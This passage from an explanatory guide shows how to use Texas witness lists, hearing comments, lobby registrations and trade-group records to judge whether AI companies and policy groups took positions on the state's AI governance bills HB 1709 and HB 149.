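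They objected mainly to the cost, arguing that the draft's compliance duties and penalties would drive technology investment out of Texas and hurt small companies most, because large ones could afford the paperwork. They also thought the draft gave open-source projects too little protection. They cited Colorado as a warning, since its governor had voiced concerns about the state's AI law as soon as it was enacted and urged Congress to set a federal standard. They recommended Utah's lighter rules instead.

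The letter is good evidence of what these groups thought of the draft, but weaker evidence of what they thought of HB 1709. In the Fortune article *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, Meyer (2025) reported two differences between the texts. The draft covered AI systems that were a "contributing factor" in a consequential decision, whereas the filed bill covered only those that were a "substantial factor". The filed bill also had much higher fines, of up to $200,000 per violation. The letter's argument about small businesses is also weaker against the filed bill, which had an exemption for them.

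The signers came from 21 organizations, counting only the first affiliation each person gave. Many were state think tanks from outside Texas, such as the Freedom Foundation of Minnesota and the Oklahoma Council for Public Affairs, and no AI company signed.

Of the 21 organizations on the letter, only Americans for Prosperity later appears on an HB 149 witness list. Czerniawski, who testified for the group in the House, signed the letter along with its Texas director, Genevieve Collins. The other 20 may have been satisfied with the narrower bill or may have had nobody in Austin on the day, so their absence from the lists doesn't show that they had come to accept TRAIGA.

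Meyer's article adds critics who did not sign. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said that existing antidiscrimination laws already applied to AI and that any further rules should be federal. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, objected to the impact assessments because each substantial modification would require a new one, and companies modify frontier language models almost every month. He said developers and the businesses using their models would be "writing and updating these compliance documents constantly".

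Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, largely supported HB 1709 but wanted it to be tougher. He mainly objected to the change to "substantial factor", which he argued would let a company escape the law by assigning an employee to rubber-stamp the AI system's recommendations. He said this had happened under New York City's rules on AI in hiring. He also thought the bill's ban on systems capable of producing sexual deepfakes raised free-speech concerns. A witness list that recorded only For or Against would have shown little of this.

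None of these three people or their organizations is on an HB 149 list. Their statements show opposition and support among policy groups, not opposition from AI companies. Alphabet and Microsoft help fund Omaar's think tank, but that doesn't show that either company opposed HB 1709. Evidence of a company's position would have to come from its own letters or statements, or from a trade group's statement that named it.

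### Comments from groups not on the lists

The Texas House of Representatives compiled the online comments on HB 149 at 8:25 p.m. on 26 March, a minute after the committee adjourned. There are only four comments, two of them from trade associations that are on neither witness list. The others are from the Texas e-Health Alliance, which also registered as a witness, and a private individual who supported the bill.

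The Insights Association, which represents market research companies, supported the bill. Its chief executive, Melanie Courtright, wrote that the group would prefer federal regulation but considered HB 149 "a sensible, measured approach at the state level". She praised its focus on knowingly abusive behavior and its sandbox program.

Holly Deshields commented for the Business Software Alliance, a software trade association. She asked the committee to consider how the section on prohibited uses would affect business software companies. She took no position in the comment, so it would be wrong to count the Alliance as an opponent. She also promised to send details in writing, but they are not in the compilation. If the Alliance sent them, they may have gone directly to the committee or to Capriglione's office.

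Adding the comments to the witness lists would count the Texas e-Health Alliance twice. The comments also have no For, Against or On label, so the reader has to work out each position from the text.

The compilation also omits some of what groups sent. It does not include NetChoice's written testimony against HB 149, which was addressed to the same committee. A group's own website may therefore be the only public source for its position.

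### What lobby registrations disclose

Texas lobbyists register with the Texas Ethics Commission, which enforces the state's lobby law, and this registration is separate from registering as a witness. The lobby law covers direct communication with state officials or their staff, including by letter or email, to influence legislation or agency decisions.

According to the Texas Ethics Commission's *Lobbying in Texas* (2025), people had to register in 2025 if they received more than $1,930 in a calendar quarter to lobby. They also had to register if they spent more than $970 in a quarter on such things as meals, gifts and entertainment for officials. Several exceptions matter for HB 149:

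- Pay for testimony or written comments does not count toward the $1,930 if the public records of a legislative hearing document them. Somebody hired only to testify may therefore appear on a witness list but not in the lobby filings.
- People who lobby for no more than 40 paid hours in a quarter, including preparation, do not have to register because of their pay, however high it is. A consultant could spend five full days on a bill without registering, provided that he or she stayed under the spending limit.
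- Government employees do not have to register for work they do in their official role, so the staff of the Department of Information Resources and the attorney general's office would not normally be in the filings.
- A company does not have to register if all it does is pay somebody else to lobby. Readers should look for it among the lobbyists' clients.

A registration shows who is paying the lobbyist, roughly how much, and which broad subjects the lobbyist works on. Under the Texas Ethics Commission's *Reporting Subject Matter*, the lobbyist marks these subjects on a list of categories. The commission's *2026 Lobbyists Ordered By Subject Matter* (2025) begins with "Aeronautics", "Agriculture" and "Amusements Games Sports". The rule requires a docket number when the lobbyist is trying to influence a state agency's decision, but it doesn't require a bill number or a position on a bill. A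 registration can therefore show that an AI company had a lobbyist in Texas, but not whether the lobbyist worked on HB 149 or supported it.

The most useful file for checking a company is the Texas Ethics Commission's yearly list of lobbyists by client. In the *2024 Lobbyist With Clients Ordered By Client Name* (2025), for example, the first client is a driving school, which has a lobbyist from 13 April to 31 December 2024. The entry has pay code 03, which meant between $53,810 and $107,609.99 that year, and the label "prospect", which means that the lobbyist reported expected pay rather than money already received.

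The dollar range for each pay code can change from year to year, so the codes need to be checked against the key for the right year. Code 01 meant less than $21,520 in 2024 but less than $22,240 in the Texas Ethics Commission's *2026 Lobbyist With Clients Ordered By Client Name* (2026). Each range covers all of the lobbyist's work for that client, so it can't be treated as spending on one bill. If a company has several lobbyists, adding their ranges gives only a wide range for the total.

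If a lobbyist started working for a client after the governor signed HB 149 on 22 June 2025, that listing is not evidence that the client lobbied on the bill. Registrations expire at the end of each year, so the 2024 list is the one to use for the 2024 draft. The lobby statute, reproduced in the Texas Ethics Commission's *Registration of Lobbyists* (2019), requires the commission to keep lobby reports for at least four years, so anyone relying on the 2024 filings should save a copy.

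A change in the thresholds for lobbyist registration will make comparisons with later sessions harder. The thresholds used to rise with inflation, which the Texas Ethics Commission's deputy general counsel, quoted in Rivera Labiosa's *Everything's Bigger in Texas* (2026), said had "blown these up to unreasonable levels". The commission's *Adopted Rules* (2026) cut them to $1,200 in pay and $650 in spending, starting 7 June 2026. If more AI lobbyists register for the 2027 session than did for 2025, the lower thresholds may explain part of the increase.

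### AI companies and their trade groups

Lobby filings reveal little about a single bill, as those for Elon Musk's companies show. An analysis of state data by The Texas Newsroom, a collaboration of public radio stations, found that Tesla, SpaceX and the social media company X Corp. had hired more Texas lobbyists in 2025 than in any other year since 2021 (ProPublica, 2025). The 12 lobbyists spent tens of thousands of dollars on things like gifts and meals for officials and others, but in most cases the law did not require them to name the politicians or the client they were working for. None of this shows whether they worked on HB 149. X Corp.'s registration For SB 2420, the app store bill, is better evidence of its views on that bill than all of these lobby filings.

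Private correspondence would help, but it may be hard to get. McGaughy (2025) reported that the Senate had refused to release communications between lawmakers and Texas residents. The Senate's secretary, Patsy Spaw, said the law made them confidential so that people could petition the government without fear of retaliation or ridicule. That confidentiality could extend to emails from lobbyists.

Companies can also take part through a trade group. TechNet registered On HB 149 in both chambers, but that doesn't show where each AI developer among its members stood. A trade group may take a position that some members dislike, and a member with little interest in a bill may leave it to others. TechNet's On registration might even be a compromise between members who wanted to support the bill and members who wanted to oppose it.

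On SB 2420, TechNet registered Against and X Corp. registered For, so inferring X Corp.'s position from TechNet's would have given the wrong answer, whether or not X Corp. was a member.

Membership also changes, so TechNet's current member list does not establish who belonged in spring 2025. Readers would need an archived copy from that time. Even then, membership supports only a statement such as "the company belonged to a trade group that testified On the bill". For the same reason, the Insights Association's comment shows the support of one organization, not of the 370 or more Texas members it mentions.

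### How researchers use witness lists

Political scientists have used Texas witness lists on a much larger scale. Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024), in *CHORUS*, compiled roughly 13 million positions on bills in 17 state legislatures. Texas is not one of the eight states in the dataset that require lobbyists to disclose their positions, so its entries come from testimony records. Those entries cover 1997 to 2021, before TRAIGA.

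The Texas data still give a useful baseline for HB 149. About 14% of the Texas positions are neutral, the highest share among the 11 states with testimony records. On HB 149, 19 of 29 were neutral, or about 66%. The Texas data include private individuals, who may be less likely than organizations to register as neutral, so the mix of witnesses could account for some of the gap. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it, and HB 149 does look unusual.

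Hall and colleagues found that neutral positions were much more common in lobbying records than in testimony. They suggest that groups prefer to negotiate a bill's wording in private, and that a neutral position in a lobbying record can hide what a group wants. Both explanations could apply to an On registration at a hearing, but one cannot distinguish between them using the data.

Reading the lists by computer can also introduce errors. The team saved copies of the original web pages and PDFs, then wrote programs to extract the names and positions. They compared the results with hand-checked samples, and for most of the testimony data they stopped improving the programs at 95% accuracy. That accuracy is reasonable for millions of records, but on a bill with 29 entries it would mean one or two mistakes, and a single mistake could remove the only registration Against HB 149.

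The same organization often appeared under several names, as the Department of Information Resources does on the HB 149 lists. In Massachusetts, matching the variants reduced 4,371 apparent organizations to slightly over 2,670. Both the matching and the removal of private individuals from the interest group counts were imperfect.

The researchers looked for coalitions using a statistical model that sorts groups by which bills they support and oppose, leaving out neutral positions. Using this method on HB 149 would discard 19 of the 29 entries, including every registration by TechNet and the Texas Association of Business. Reading the lists by hand is quicker and more informative for a bill like this one.

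### Checking whether a company took part

The records below are listed in the order they are worth checking. The first two take minutes, while the last may take months and produce nothing.

| Record | How to search it | What it means if the company is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Witness lists on HB 149 | Look for the company's name, its parent and subsidiaries, and the surnames of its known representatives | Probably nobody testified under its name; less certain that nobody registered |
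| House comments on HB 149 | Read all four | It may have sent a text directly to the committee or a lawmaker |
| Statements on HB 1709 and the 2024 draft | Search the company's website and the press for "TRAIGA" as well as the bill number; check the witness lists of the House's 2024 select committee on AI, under the 88th Legislature | It may have had no public position, or have left the matter to a trade group |
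| Lobby lists for 2024 and 2025 | Search by client, then check the dates and pay codes | No registered lobbyist reported it as a client; lobbying below the thresholds remains possible |
| Trade groups | Find the members as of spring 2025, then any statement that names the company | No sign that it acted through the groups checked |
| Recordings and correspondence | Watch the hearings and floor debates; request emails and drafts | A refusal to release emails is not evidence either way |

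If a company appears only in the lobby lists, we know that it had a registered lobbyist in Texas, but not whether it was involved with HB 149. If it appears in none of these records, it is accurate to say that there is no public evidence that it took part. Saying that it stayed out of the debate would require more evidence, such as a statement from the company.
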